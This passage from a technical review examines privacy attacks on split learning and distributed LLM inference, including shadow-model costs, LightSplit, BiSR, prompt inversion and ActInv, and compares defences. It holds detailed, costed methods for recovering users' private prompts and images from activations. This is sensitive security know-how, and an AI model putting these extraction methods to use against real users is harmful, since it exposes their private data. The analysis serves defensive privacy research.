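This holds for every attacker, but it is hard to turn into a useful number. H(x|z) depends on the entropy of the images, which nobody can calculate exactly, so Xia and colleagues substitute a constant. They estimate the rest by assuming the activations follow a Gaussian mixture.

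The bound is also too loose to certify that a photograph is safe. Published image models compress CIFAR-10 from 8 bits per colour value to about 3, which implies an entropy of at most about −5 bits per value on the 0 to 1 scale. Even if the activations contained no information about the image, the minimum error guaranteed by the formula would be at most about 0.00006, roughly a thousandth of the flat-colour error.

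Xia and colleagues' entropy estimate can still guide training. They added it to the training loss of several existing defences and attacked each with a decoder that had full access to the client's layers and training images. They split VGG11 after two convolutional layers, and every defence included a narrow layer that compressed the activations. In adversarial training, the client trains its layers to defeat a simulated decoder. The table gives mean squared errors on new CIFAR-10 images.

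| Defence | Accuracy | Error | Error with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0014 | – |
| Compression only | 90.9% | 0.0041 | 0.0058 |
| Decorrelation | 89.5% | 0.0082 | 0.0093 |
| Dropout | 87.8% | 0.0104 | 0.0134 |
| Noise with adversarial training | 87.8% | 0.0336 | 0.0355 |

The entropy term raised the reconstruction error in every case and changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. But most of the protection came from the defence it was added to. Decorrelation gave little protection here, because an attacker who knows the weights can train a decoder on the client's own protected activations.

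### LightSplit: sending fewer numbers

*LightSplit* proposes that the client discard most of the information in its activations. The server creates a random d × k matrix R with orthonormal columns and shares it with the clients. Each client multiplies its vector of d activations, z, by Rᵀ and sends the resulting k numbers, which the server multiplies by R to restore the original shape. At split level 7, eightfold compression reduces 4,096 activations to 512 numbers, far fewer than the 3,072 in the image. The server knows R but cannot recover the parts of z that the projection removed.

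Random projections roughly preserve the distances between activations, which helps the server's layers still tell the classes apart. An optional second component, within-class compaction, adds a penalty to the client's loss when images of the same class have different projected activations. Ideally, the server would then learn what a typical ship looks like but not which ship the client has.

In the tests, SDAR's shadow model used the same projection as the client. The table gives mean squared error, then SSIM, for the U-shaped form on CIFAR-10. "Learned compression" is a trained layer that reduces the number of activation maps.

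| Protection | Level 4 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 / 0.83 | 0.023 / 0.57 |
| Learned compression, 8× | 0.018 / 0.68 | 0.049 / 0.27 |
| Projection, 8× | 0.016 / 0.52 | 0.030 / 0.36 |
| Projection, 32× | 0.024 / 0.35 | 0.100 / 0.08 |
| Projection, 8×, strong compaction | 0.019 / 0.53 | 0.110 / 0.09 |
| Projection, 32×, strong compaction | 0.149 / −0.04 | 0.074 / 0.12 |

At eightfold compression, the projection alone makes the images SDAR reconstructs clearly worse, but they are still recognisable by He and colleagues' SSIM threshold of 0.3. At level 7, the learned compression protected the images better than the projection did. This does not fit the paper's claim that learned compression leaves activations easy to invert compared with the projection.

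Some of the strongest defence results probably reflect an attack that broke down during training. Errors of 0.100 and 0.149 are well above the 0.063 of a flat-colour image, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the activations and guess a flat colour. At level 7 with the 32-fold projection, SDAR's error was 0.100 in the U-shaped form but only 0.038 in the vanilla form. A more stable attack might therefore recover more of the images.

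The attacker also seems to have copied only the projection and not the compaction penalty, since *LightSplit* describes no other change to the published SDAR code. An attacker with labelled images could easily add the penalty to the shadow model's training, as Zhu and colleagues did with decorrelation.

In its evaluation against FORA, *LightSplit* included a more informative, worst-case test. It trained a decoder on the client's real images and activations, which no server would have. Without protection, this decoder reached an SSIM of 0.940 and a PSNR of 28.0 dB. With eightfold projection it reached 0.440 and 17.7 dB, and with 32-fold projection 0.314 and 16.3 dB. The projection therefore removes a lot of information whether or not the shadow model is accurate, but leaves enough for a rough picture.

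Eightfold projection also made FORA's reconstructions worse, raising their LPIPS from 0.467 to 0.628, though the attack already performed poorly without a defence. UnSplit produced the same black images at almost every setting, even for models that had failed to learn their task, so its results are little help in judging the defence.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task and on how the clients share their layers. With shared client layers and a ResNet-18, eightfold projection without compaction reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the server's multiplication by R with a trained network raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 56.5%. When each client kept its own layers, strong compaction almost halved CIFAR-10 accuracy. These experiments used different networks from the SDAR tests, so the protection and the loss of accuracy were not measured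 in the same run.

*LightSplit* offers no formal guarantee and notes that a generative model can help recover a signal from surprisingly few random measurements. Nobody has yet tested the defence against an attack that combines a shadow model with an image generator.

### Moving the cut and encryption

A deeper cut also discards information, but it takes away the reason for using split learning. Zhu and colleagues moved the cut in ResNet-20 as far as level 9, where the client runs every convolutional layer and the server has only 650 weights. Even there, SDAR's error was still falling when training ended. The ReFIL results suggest that a moderately deep cut may be more useful when combined with noise.

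Encryption avoids the copying problem because the server never has unencrypted activations for a shadow model to imitate. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. It essentially supports only addition and multiplication, so the server must approximate a neural network's other functions. The server would also have to run every forward and backward pass on encrypted data. Zhu and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for deep networks, and *LightSplit* reports that it increases computation by orders of magnitude.

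Secure multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another, adds a lot of communication as well. Zhu and colleagues argue that this would cancel the savings that make split learning attractive, though they did not measure the overhead of either method.

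## Why shadow models are costly for large language models

Large language models predict the next piece of a text, and the largest have hundreds of billions of weights. People sometimes run one across several machines because none of the machines could hold it alone. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied whether one participant in such a system can read another's prompts. Luo and Xiao had also worked on SDAR, but they ruled out its approach here. They write that training a shadow model for a language model is "impractical due to the prohibitive computational demands", since language models are so much larger than image classifiers.

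They also point out that the image attacks run during training, while their attacker works on a finished model and sees each prompt's activations only once. They assert the cost without giving a figure, but other papers contain enough numbers to estimate it.

### What the image attacks cost

Let F be the number of arithmetic operations a network needs for one image, and b the number of images in a batch. An ordinary step of split learning costs an amount proportional to b(F_f + F_g). With SDAR running, Zhu and colleagues give the cost of a step as proportional to

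b(F_f + F_g + F_f̃ + F_dec + F_D₁ + F_D₂),

where the added terms are the shadow model, the decoder and the two discriminators. The formula omits constant factors, so F_g appears only once even though the attack sends a second batch through g to train the shadow model. This hardly matters for ResNet-20, but it matters a great deal for a language model.

Zhu and colleagues also timed the attacks on CIFAR-10, using half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table gives seconds per batch of 128 images, including the ordinary training step.

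| Split level | PCAT | SDAR | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.164 | 4,213 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.164 | 5,019 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.169 | 5,718 |
| 7 | 0.132 | 0.174 | 6,930 |

At level 7, a full SDAR run of 20,000 batches therefore takes about 58 minutes. UnSplit takes almost two hours to attack a single batch, because it searches for the images and the weights again for each batch. Zhu and colleagues give no time for training without an attack, so the table does not show how much time PCAT or SDAR adds to training.

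Gao and Zhang counted operations instead. In their example, the client trains LeNet-5 on 54,000 digits and the server has 50 images of its own. To steal the client's function, PCAT passes its 50 images through the shadow model and g 2,000 times, and UnSplit passes all 54,000 private images through its copy of the client 20 times. With their figures for each network, the totals are about 44 billion operations for PCAT and 407 billion for UnSplit. For reconstructing the images, they count one pass of the shadow model per private image, which is probably too low because PCAT's refinement stage adjusts each image repeatedly.

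In this example, processing an image takes 376,510 operations in the client's layers and 58,920 in g, the server's layers. A split language model reverses the proportions, because the client keeps only a small part of the model and the server runs nearly all the rest.

### From ResNet-20 to Llama

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers, and a series of transformer blocks then processes these lists. Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta has published, comes in a version with about 7 billion weights. It uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 blocks of identical design. Each block has four square matrices that combine information from different tokens, three larger matrices that process each token separately, and two lists of scaling factors. The number of weights in a block is

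4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 + 2 × 4,096 = 202,383,360.

The client's entire part of ResNet-20 at level 7 has 124,912 weights, so a single Llama block is about 1,600 times larger. The client also needs the embedding table, which has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million. Together, the block and the table have 333.5 million weights. Yao and Li, who tried an image attack on several language models, list nearly the same figure, 333.6 million, for a one-block Llama 2 client in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*

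Training a model takes more memory than running it. With Adam, a common training method, the computer stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients, which Adam uses to set the size of each update. At four bytes per number, these take 16 bytes per weight.

| Network to train | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 client, level 7 | 124,912 | 2 MB |
| One Llama 2 block | 202 million | 3.2 GB |
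| One block and the embedding table | 333.5 million | 5.3 GB |
| The whole 7-billion-weight model | 6.74 billion | 108 GB |

The network's activations also use memory, and can use a lot when texts are long. Yao and Li state that fully fine-tuning this model, which means training it further on new data, takes more than eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The difference in computation is larger than the difference in size. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token, so one block needs about 414 billion operations for a text of 1,024 tokens. That is more than 6,000 times the roughly 63 million operations the ResNet-20 client needs for a CIFAR-10 image.

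Even so, 5.3 GB fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Split learning is meant to give the client a part of the model that a weak machine can train, and Yao and Li conclude that a normal personal computer can handle the client's share of the models they tested. Training an imitation of that share with the same architecture takes the attacker about as many resources per step as training the original takes the client. If shadow models require prohibitive resources, the main reason must be something other than the demands of each step.

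### The cost of training through g

To train the shadow model, PCAT and SDAR must run g forward and backward, though they never change its weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight and token, and passing the gradient back through g takes two more. Calculating weight updates would take another two, but the attacker needs those updates only for the networks it is training.

With language models, the client also has to use the U-shaped form. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* explains that a server that receives the labels also receives the text, because the label for each token is the next token. PCAT and SDAR therefore have to train the second shadow model, h̃, as well. For Llama 2, h̃ could be just the output layer, which has another 131 million weights.

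Suppose the client holds the embedding layer, the first block and the output layer, and the server holds the other 31 blocks. The server's blocks have 6.27 billion weights, which take up 12.5 GB at two bytes each. Two bytes give enough precision for layers that the attacker doesn't train. The table compares training the shadow models through these blocks with training f̃ alone, as FORA does. It leaves out the decoder, the discriminators and the memory for activations.

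| | Through g (PCAT, SDAR) | Without g (FORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 27 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Memory | 20 GB | 5.3 GB |
| Time for 100 million tokens | 15 hours | 40 minutes |

The times assume a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of a fast consumer graphics card. A hundred million tokens is about the size of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Yao and Li used. Nobody has established how much text a shadow model would need, so the two times are mainly useful as a comparison. Training through g multiplies the computation by about 22.

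FORA's advantage here is inferred from its design rather than measured. Its shadow model has to learn from the activations alone, and it failed on images at the deepest cut. The decoder may also need as much compute as the shadow model, since SDAR's decoder mirrors the shadow model's layers. At two bytes per number, a server that saves the activations for 100 million tokens also needs about 820 GB of storage.

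### Who could afford it

A server that is already fine-tuning the model has g in memory and the hardware to run it. Updating all the weights in its 31 blocks takes about 38 billion operations per token, so PCAT's 27 billion would add roughly 70%. If the server updates only a few weights, its normal work falls to about 25 billion operations per token, and the attack would roughly double that. The extra computation is substantial, but a company that rents out computing power could afford it.

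A volunteer in a distributed system is in a much weaker position. Luo and colleagues describe these systems as a way to run models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights on consumer hardware. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model occupy 140 GB at two bytes each. They don't fit on a volunteer's 24 GB card, so the volunteer cannot train anything through the rest of the model.

Leaving out g does not necessarily help this attacker, because the volunteer may receive activations from the middle of the model. A block in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has about 856 million weights and takes 13.7 GB of memory to train. A volunteer whose part begins at the 40th block would have to imitate the 39 blocks before it, which would take over 500 GB. Luo and colleagues are right that the attack is prohibitive for this volunteer.

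But in their setting the attacker does not need a shadow model. Any participant can run the client's part of the software, submit its own prompts, and record the activations that reach the layers it hosts. This query access, which an attacker in split learning lacks, lets the attacker learn the link between tokens and activations directly, as Luo and colleagues do. One of their attacks does use a "shadow LLM", but this is a ready-made model such as GPT-2 that fills in missing words. They do not train it, and it does not imitate any hidden layers.

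The attacker also needs far fewer resources when the client starts from a public model, because the attacker can download the same weights and use the original layers as f̃ without training. Fine-tuning then makes the client's layers differ from the public version, often through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. For the one-block Llama 2 client, Yao and Li list 131,100 trainable weights under LoRA, almost the same number as in the ResNet-20 client. An attacker who wanted to follow the fine-tuning would need only about 2 MB of memory for those weights, their gradients and Adam's averages, although each pass would still run through the full block.

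The argument that shadow models are costly therefore applies most strongly to an attacker who lacks the client's weights, cannot query its layers and cannot run most of the model. An attack requires fewer resources if any one of these limits is removed, and the first two often do not apply.

### Obstacles other than cost

Some problems in moving these attacks from images to text would remain even with more computing power. An attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but not a token, which is either right or wrong. The attacker can instead search for the numbers that represent each token in the embedding table and choose the nearest token at the end, as Yao and Li did. This rounding can correct small errors, but it makes the share of tokens recovered hard to predict from the size of the error. When Yao and Li attacked OPT, a family of language models released by Meta, with one, two and three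 blocks on the client, the mean squared errors of the embeddings were 0.38, 0.33 and 0.37, but the share of tokens recovered fell from 43.6% to 17.3% and then 3.8%.

Seeing each prompt only once should not hinder SDAR or FORA much, because they compare large collections of activations and do not need repeated views of the same example. A server that handles many prompts would collect plenty of activations, all produced by layers that do not change. The attacker does lose access to the intermediate versions of g, but PCAT still worked without them, though less well.

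The attacker may also not know what the private texts are about. If a model classifies ten kinds of object, the attacker can tell what images to collect, but users can ask a chatbot about anything. PCAT and SDAR also need labelled auxiliary data, which the attacker would have no trouble finding for a language model because any ordinary text comes with its own labels. However, that text might lack the names, codes or technical terms in a particular client's documents.

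### UnSplit on language models

Yao and Li tested UnSplit on six language models in the U-shaped form. They adapted it by starting the server's copy of the client from the public weights instead of random ones.

The attack runs for 100 rounds, each with 100 steps for the embeddings and 100 for the weights, so a batch of four texts takes 20,000 steps. Under the assumptions above, attacking a one-block Llama 2 client would take about half an hour for a batch with 1,024 tokens per text. UnSplit avoids g, but it has to repeat this work for every batch.

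The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered from WikiText-103 with one block on the client. The first-step attack uses activations from before the client updates any weights, and the second-step attack uses activations from after one update. The last column is for clients that used LoRA.

| Model | Client's weights | First step | Second step | Second step, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5 million | 82.6% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
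| OPT | 157.6 million | 43.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 | 333.6 million | 36.1% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 349.2 million | 29.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen 1.5 | 361.8 million | 11.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 | 743.6 million | 19.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Yao and Li conclude that larger clients are harder to attack. The first-step results mostly fit this, although Llama 3 leaked more than Qwen despite being twice as large. Clients with more blocks were also harder to attack, and with four GPT-2 blocks the attack failed even at the first step.

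The first-step figures probably understate the risk. The server knows the client's exact weights at that point, so it could hold them fixed and search only for the text. UnSplit instead keeps adjusting weights that are already correct.

The collapse at the second step is harder to explain. When fine-tuning the whole model, Yao and Li used a learning rate of 0.000005, and Adam's first update changes each weight by about that amount. The public weights should therefore still closely match the client's.

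Yao and Li attribute the collapse partly to dropout, because the server cannot determine which activations the client has set to zero. When they turned dropout off, the second-step attack recovered over 80% of tokens from GPT-2 and over 50% from OPT. Turning it off made little difference at the first step, which would be odd if dropout had been active there. It may have been off during the client's first step in the original runs. If so, the difference between the two steps would mainly reflect whether the client was using dropout.

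The attack also worked less well on longer texts. At the second step on GPT-2, it recovered over 80% of tokens when texts had at most 128 tokens, but under 1% when they had 256. Yao and Li attribute this to longer texts having more dimensions to reconstruct. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations for the first 128 tokens do not depend on what follows, and those tokens should be as recoverable from a long text as from a short one. The failure therefore seems to come from the search, and a server might avoid it by attacking the beginning of a text first.

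They also blame layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations using their mean and variance, arguing that the server does not know these values. This looks mistaken, because layer normalisation calculates both values afresh from each token's activations and keeps no running record of them, so a correct guess at the text would reproduce them. In the experiment meant to support their explanation, the server's copy processed the client's private text before the attack, which may have helped in some other way.

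Yao and Li conclude that split learning can preserve privacy when clients fine-tune language models. That conclusion is broad given that they tested only one attack, UnSplit, which was the weakest of the attacks on images. They did not test decoders trained on auxiliary data because they consider it unrealistic for a server to have text like the client's, and they argue that if it did, the client's privacy would already be lost. But a server can collect public emails without knowing what a particular company's emails contain, and the image attacks worked with auxiliary data that shared no examples with the private set. They also did not test PCAT or SDAR, so their results do not show whether a trained shadow model would work on text.

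The paper proposes that the client defend itself by using public text in the first step and private text afterwards. This works only if the attack fails from the second step onwards, and the paper's own results without dropout and with short texts contradict that.

### Split fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion

The clearest evidence that public weights can replace a trained shadow model comes from a large image generator. *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies users who adapt Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a specific subject, such as a pet, using a few photographs. In the U-shaped split, the client runs the first layers and the server runs most of the rest. The client uses LoRA, so its original weights never change, and the server can download a copy of them.

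Wang and colleagues attacked the client after about 400 training steps. In their main attack, the server runs 20,000 steps of a pixel search, like that of He and colleagues, on the downloaded layers. Judging by sample pictures, the results were about as good as when the server had the client's current weights, and better than UnSplit's, even though UnSplit started from the weights of an earlier public version. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. For its tests of defences, the paper describes a computer with a single RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory.

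Running more layers on the client did not protect the images from this search. Stable Diffusion's network sends the outputs of its early blocks directly to its late blocks as well as to the next block, so a client that runs more early blocks has to send all their outputs to the server. Moving the cut from the first block to the third raised the client's share of the trainable weights from 6% to 36%, but the reconstructed images became clearer.

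The server can also use the downloaded layers to train a decoder. The results depended heavily on the auxiliary data. When Wang and colleagues trained the decoder on FFHQ faces, it produced poor images of a toy duck and a dog. It did better on photographs of two well-known executives, but the people were still hard to recognise. The server had a close copy of the client's layers in every case, so a better shadow model would have made little difference.

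In a test on 100 brain scans, the decoder reached an SSIM of 0.41 and a PSNR of 12.2 dB, while the search scored −0.23 and −2.3 dB. Wang and colleagues still considered the search more effective, because its pictures showed blurred but discernible structures and the decoder's were mostly black. The search's mean squared error was 1.71, which is impossible if both images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so its output was probably on the wrong scale. A mostly black picture can also score fairly well against a scan with a large black background.

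Wang and colleagues argue that PCAT and hijacking would work poorly in this setting, though they tested neither. When the client had photographs of a single subject, fine-tuning lasted only 400 to 2,000 steps, while hijacking needed about 3,000 to reconstruct faces accurately. The client also had as few as four photographs, so a discriminator that compares the client's activations with the shadow model's would have very little data to learn from, however much computing power the server had. The argument is weaker for the brain scans, where the client had about 13,400 images and trained for about 3,350 steps.

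## Recovering text without training a shadow model

In the attacks on images, the attacker uses a shadow model to produce pairs of images and activations for training a decoder, and to calculate how changing a guessed image would change the activations. Attackers of language models can often do one or both without imitating the client's layers. Those who can run their own text through the layers can collect pairs of text and activations directly, and those who know the weights can also calculate the effect of changing a guess.

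### Reading one token at a time

In volunteer systems such as Petals, which Luo and colleagues studied, a participant can submit its own prompts and record the activations that reach the layers it hosts without breaking the protocol. The attacker must then learn from these labelled examples how to recover text from other people's activations.

The activation at each position depends on the current token and all the tokens before it. Earlier attacks therefore trained a transformer to write out the whole sentence, which took a lot of data and worked mainly on short texts. Luo and colleagues found a simpler way after comparing "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the activations differed greatly at the fourth token but only slightly at the four tokens after it. The activation at position i is roughly

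eᵢ = a(tᵢ) + c(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where the first term depends on the current token and is much larger than the second, which depends on the earlier ones.

Activations for the same token therefore form a cluster, whatever sentence the token appears in. This makes reconstruction a classification task: a small network takes one activation and predicts its token from the model's vocabulary. Because each activation is classified separately, a long prompt is no harder to reconstruct than a short one, and a wrong guess at one token does not affect the next. The attacker also doesn't need a copy of the layers before its own.

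### Three attackers with different resources

Luo and colleagues tested three attackers. The table shows how many tokens each had to submit to attack Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, and what that many tokens would have cost at Google's late-2024 prices for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Attacker | Auxiliary text | Tokens submitted | Equivalent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | same kind as the private prompts | 2.4 million | $3.00 |
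| Second | a different kind | 73.2 million | $91.44 |
| Third | none | 32,064 to 513,024 | $0.04 to $0.64 |

The first attacker trains the classifier on its auxiliary text, and about 200 examples of each token are enough. The classifier recovered over 90% of tokens at every layer tested in four models. On GPT-2, accuracy was 99.7% after the first layer and 94.1% after the last.

The second attacker also has to recover tokens that don't appear in its auxiliary text. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from Wikipedia prompts but only 61% from a collection of questions, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions never appeared in its training data. For each missing token, the attacker submits 256 random sequences that end in that token. Random sequences work because the last token largely determines the activation.

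The third attacker may see each token only once or a few times, which is too few examples to train a good classifier from the start. It works in three phases:

1. It compares each private activation with its labelled examples and finds the nearest tokens. It accepts the nearest one only if the others are much further away.
2. It adds the accepted activations to its examples, trains a classifier on the larger set, and labels more activations.
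3. It fills the remaining gaps from the five nearest candidates, using an ordinary language model to judge which fits the sentence.

The first phase converts the distances into probabilities p and accepts a token only if the entropy, −Σ p log p, is below 0.05. With two candidates, the nearer one needs a probability above about 99.1%.

The next table gives the percentage of tokens recovered after the first layer, near the middle and after the last layer. The second attacker trained on Wikipedia and attacked prompts containing personal details. The third attacked Wikipedia text, first with one example per token and then with 16.

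| Model | Second attacker | Third, 1 example | Third, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4 / 84.4 / 80.7 | 92.1 / 40.4 / 13.9 | 100.0 / 59.6 / 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 92.1 / 89.5 / 81.1 | 87.5 / 51.2 / 12.7 | 95.0 / 70.1 / 33.4 |
| GPT-2 | 92.6 / 91.4 / 83.9 | – | – |
| BERT | 98.3 / 95.8 / 86.0 | – | – |

Luo and colleagues summarise the results as over 90% for the first two attackers and typically above 50% for the third. This summary overstates the results for deep layers. After the last layer, the second attacker recovered 81% to 86%, and the third stayed below 50% even with 16 examples per token.

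The current token is harder to recover from late activations, partly because the clusters spread out and overlap, and partly because the later layers are computing a prediction of the next token. When Luo and colleagues applied Phi-3.5's output layer to the final activations, the result matched the current token less than 1% of the time and the next token 44% of the time. An attacker with access to that layer could use it to recover much of the text, shifted by one token.

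All four models are small by current standards, with at most 36 layers. Luo and colleagues saw similar clusters in an 80-layer version of Llama 3.1 but did not attack it.

### Starting from the public weights

A server in split fine-tuning usually cannot query the client's layers, but it often knows what their weights were before training began. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, built an attack on this knowledge called BiSR ("bidirectional semi-white-box reconstruction"). The server is passive, and the client uses the U-shaped form. The attack has three stages:

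1. The server runs auxiliary text through the public version of the client's first layers and trains a small decoder to recover the text. It then applies the decoder to the client's activations to obtain a draft.
2. It corrects the draft using the gradient that the client returns from its final layers.
3. It adjusts the draft's embeddings until the public layers turn them into activations close to the client's, then picks the nearest token at each position.

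The second stage works because a language model's label for each token is the next token. Although the client keeps its labels, the gradient depends on them. Suppose the client's final part is a single output layer with weights W. It receives activations z, computes the probabilities p = softmax(Wz), and returns the gradient

Wᵀ(p − y),

where y is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. The server sent z and has a public copy of W, so only y is unknown. In the experiments on Llama 2, the client also held the last five blocks, which makes the formula much more complicated. The server instead searches for labels that would produce a gradient close to the one it received.

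Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with the first six of its 32 blocks on the client. The auxiliary text was news articles in which GPT-4 had replaced names, dates and other details. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 100%.

| Private text | Decoder without public weights | Gradients only | Decoder with public weights | Full BiSR |
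|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (names, dates and similar details) | 50.0 | 80.2 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 84.9 | 65.1 | 92.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 42.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Everyday practical questions | 32.6 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia | 47.2 | 74.4 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

For the first column, the attacker trained its decoder with an encoder that had the client's architecture but not the public weights. This still recovered some text, which is surprising because nothing in the training tied the encoder to the client's layers. The encoder may have kept the public embedding table, whose entries change fairly little in a transformer's early blocks. Using the public weights raised the score on all five kinds of text, by up to 50 points.

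BiSR also worked on GPT-2 and on ChatGLM3, which has 6 billion weights, with scores between 86% and 100%. The attack can run on much less powerful hardware than training a whole language model requires, because its decoder is a single recurrent layer with 256 units.

The decoder's accuracy depends heavily on its auxiliary text. A decoder trained on programming tasks scored 95.8% on other programming tasks but 39.1% on the sensitive words in news articles. When Chen and colleagues trained it on news with every name and date replaced by a tag such as "person", it recovered 74% of the sensitive words, compared with 96% when the articles contained substitute names. The attacker therefore needs text that contains names, but they don't have to be the client's own. The later stages make up for much of a poor match between the auxiliary text and the client's text, as the result for programming tasks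 shows.

Larger batches weakened the second and third stages but not the decoder. Chen and colleagues attribute such losses partly to averaging gradients across a batch. Federated learning has this problem, but it should not arise here because the server receives separate activations and gradients for each text. The server could attack the texts one at a time, so a larger batch probably gives little protection.

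### How close fine-tuned weights stay to the public ones

BiSR relies on what Chen and colleagues call the "not-too-far" property. Fine-tuning changes the client's layers, but not enough to stop a decoder trained on the public version from working. To test this, they first trained the client's part of Llama 2 on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps. The size of the trained adjustments grew by about two thirds, yet BiSR's score on everyday questions stayed between 92% and 96%. Using the original Llama 2 weights, BiSR also scored 96.5% against Vicuna, a chatbot other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2.

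The same approach worked poorly on an image classifier. Chen and colleagues trained decoders on the sixth-layer activations of RoBERTa, a language model, and ViT, a vision transformer of similar size. They then fine-tuned both models and tested the decoders again. The text decoder performed about as well after two passes of fine-tuning over the training data, while the image decoder became much worse as fine-tuning continued.

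Chen and colleagues suggest that the property may be specific to language models. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and the comparison also favours text. A slight change in an activation usually leaves the nearest token, and therefore the text score, unchanged, but it may alter every pixel of a reconstructed image. The fine-tuning method also matters, since the public weights of Stable Diffusion were still good enough to reconstruct images when the client used LoRA.

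### Searching through 60 layers

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, March 2025) sets a harder task. Four participants split the 80 layers of Llama-65B, and the attacker holds the last 20. The attacker knows all the model's weights and has to recover the prompt from the output of the first 60 layers.

This is the text version of the search with known weights that He and colleagues used on images. The attacker adjusts a guessed embedding v at each position until the layers F turn the guesses into the observed activations A. Many wrong guesses come close, and most of them correspond to no real text. Image searches deal with the same problem by favouring smooth pictures. Qu and colleagues instead penalise embeddings that lie far from every token, by minimising

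‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²,

where E(t) is the embedding of token t. They then choose the tokens from left to right. At each position, the attacker lists the ten tokens nearest to the optimised embedding and ten that a smaller language model considers likely to come next. It runs each candidate through the layers and keeps the one whose activation is closest to the observed one.

Checking every token in the vocabulary this way would, in principle, recover the prompt exactly. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so an attacker could find the first token by its perfect match, then the second, and so on. This would take tens of thousands of trials per position, which the shortlist reduces to at most 20.

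On 150 airline reviews, the attack recovered 88.4% of tokens. It recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full, because many consist of several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole term wrong. The attack needed both the penalty and the left-to-right check to reach 88.4%. With neither, the search recovered 38.5% of tokens. The penalty alone raised this to 54.9%, and the check alone to 65.1%.

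Depth had surprisingly little effect on accuracy, which fell from 93.2% when the attacker had to invert 16 layers to 87.5% when it had to invert 64. In the image attacks, by contrast, a few extra layers often reduced a clear picture to a flat colour.

Qu and colleagues also attacked models whose owners had fine-tuned them with LoRA and kept the adjustments secret. The attacker starts from the public weights and alternates between searching for the prompt and adjusting its estimate of the LoRA matrices. The attack recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chatbot based on Llama. UnSplit alternates similarly, so this success is further evidence that UnSplit failed on language models because of its search or dropout, not because the models provide any protection.

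The attack avoids training a shadow model but still needs a lot of memory. Sixty layers of Llama-65B have about 49 billion weights, which take up 97 GB at two bytes each. If the weights fit in memory, 2,000 search steps on a 100-token prompt would take roughly 13 minutes at the 50 trillion operations per second assumed in the previous section. A volunteer with a 24 GB card would have to rent a larger machine or repeatedly load the weights in pieces. Qu and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough computing power, which is reasonable because the attacker can store the activations and run the attack later.

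### A simpler search at shallow cuts

Fan and Wang reported in *What Does the Server See?* (May 2026) that many of these components are unnecessary. Their attack, ActInv, starts from the embeddings of random tokens and adjusts them all together for 2,000 steps to match the client's activations. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token. It uses no penalty term, left-to-right check or second language model. In their setup, the server knows all the weights and the client runs the first five blocks.

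ActInv recovered at least 98% of tokens from six versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights, and 92% to 99% from four versions of Falcon3. Fan and Wang compared ActInv with earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B, using general questions as prompts. They scored each attack by averaging precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall, the share of original tokens recovered.

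| Attack | No defence | Half of the activations set to zero | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 43.1% | 18.6% | 0.22 |
| TBS, a search over part of the vocabulary | 88.3% | 82.0% | 7.43 |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.5% | 95.6% | 9.59 |
| ActInv | 99.5% | 96.6% | 7.20 |

On shortened prompts, ActInv and SipIt, which tests tokens one at a time, both recovered 99.7%. ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt, while SipIt took 4.92. The exact times are uncertain because Fan and Wang elsewhere estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, perhaps for a smaller model.

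Luo and colleagues' attack scored low, but it does not use the weights, which all the other attacks in the table have. It may also have had too few training examples, since Qwen3's vocabulary is several times larger than Phi-3.5's. The time listed for it excludes collecting data and training the classifier.

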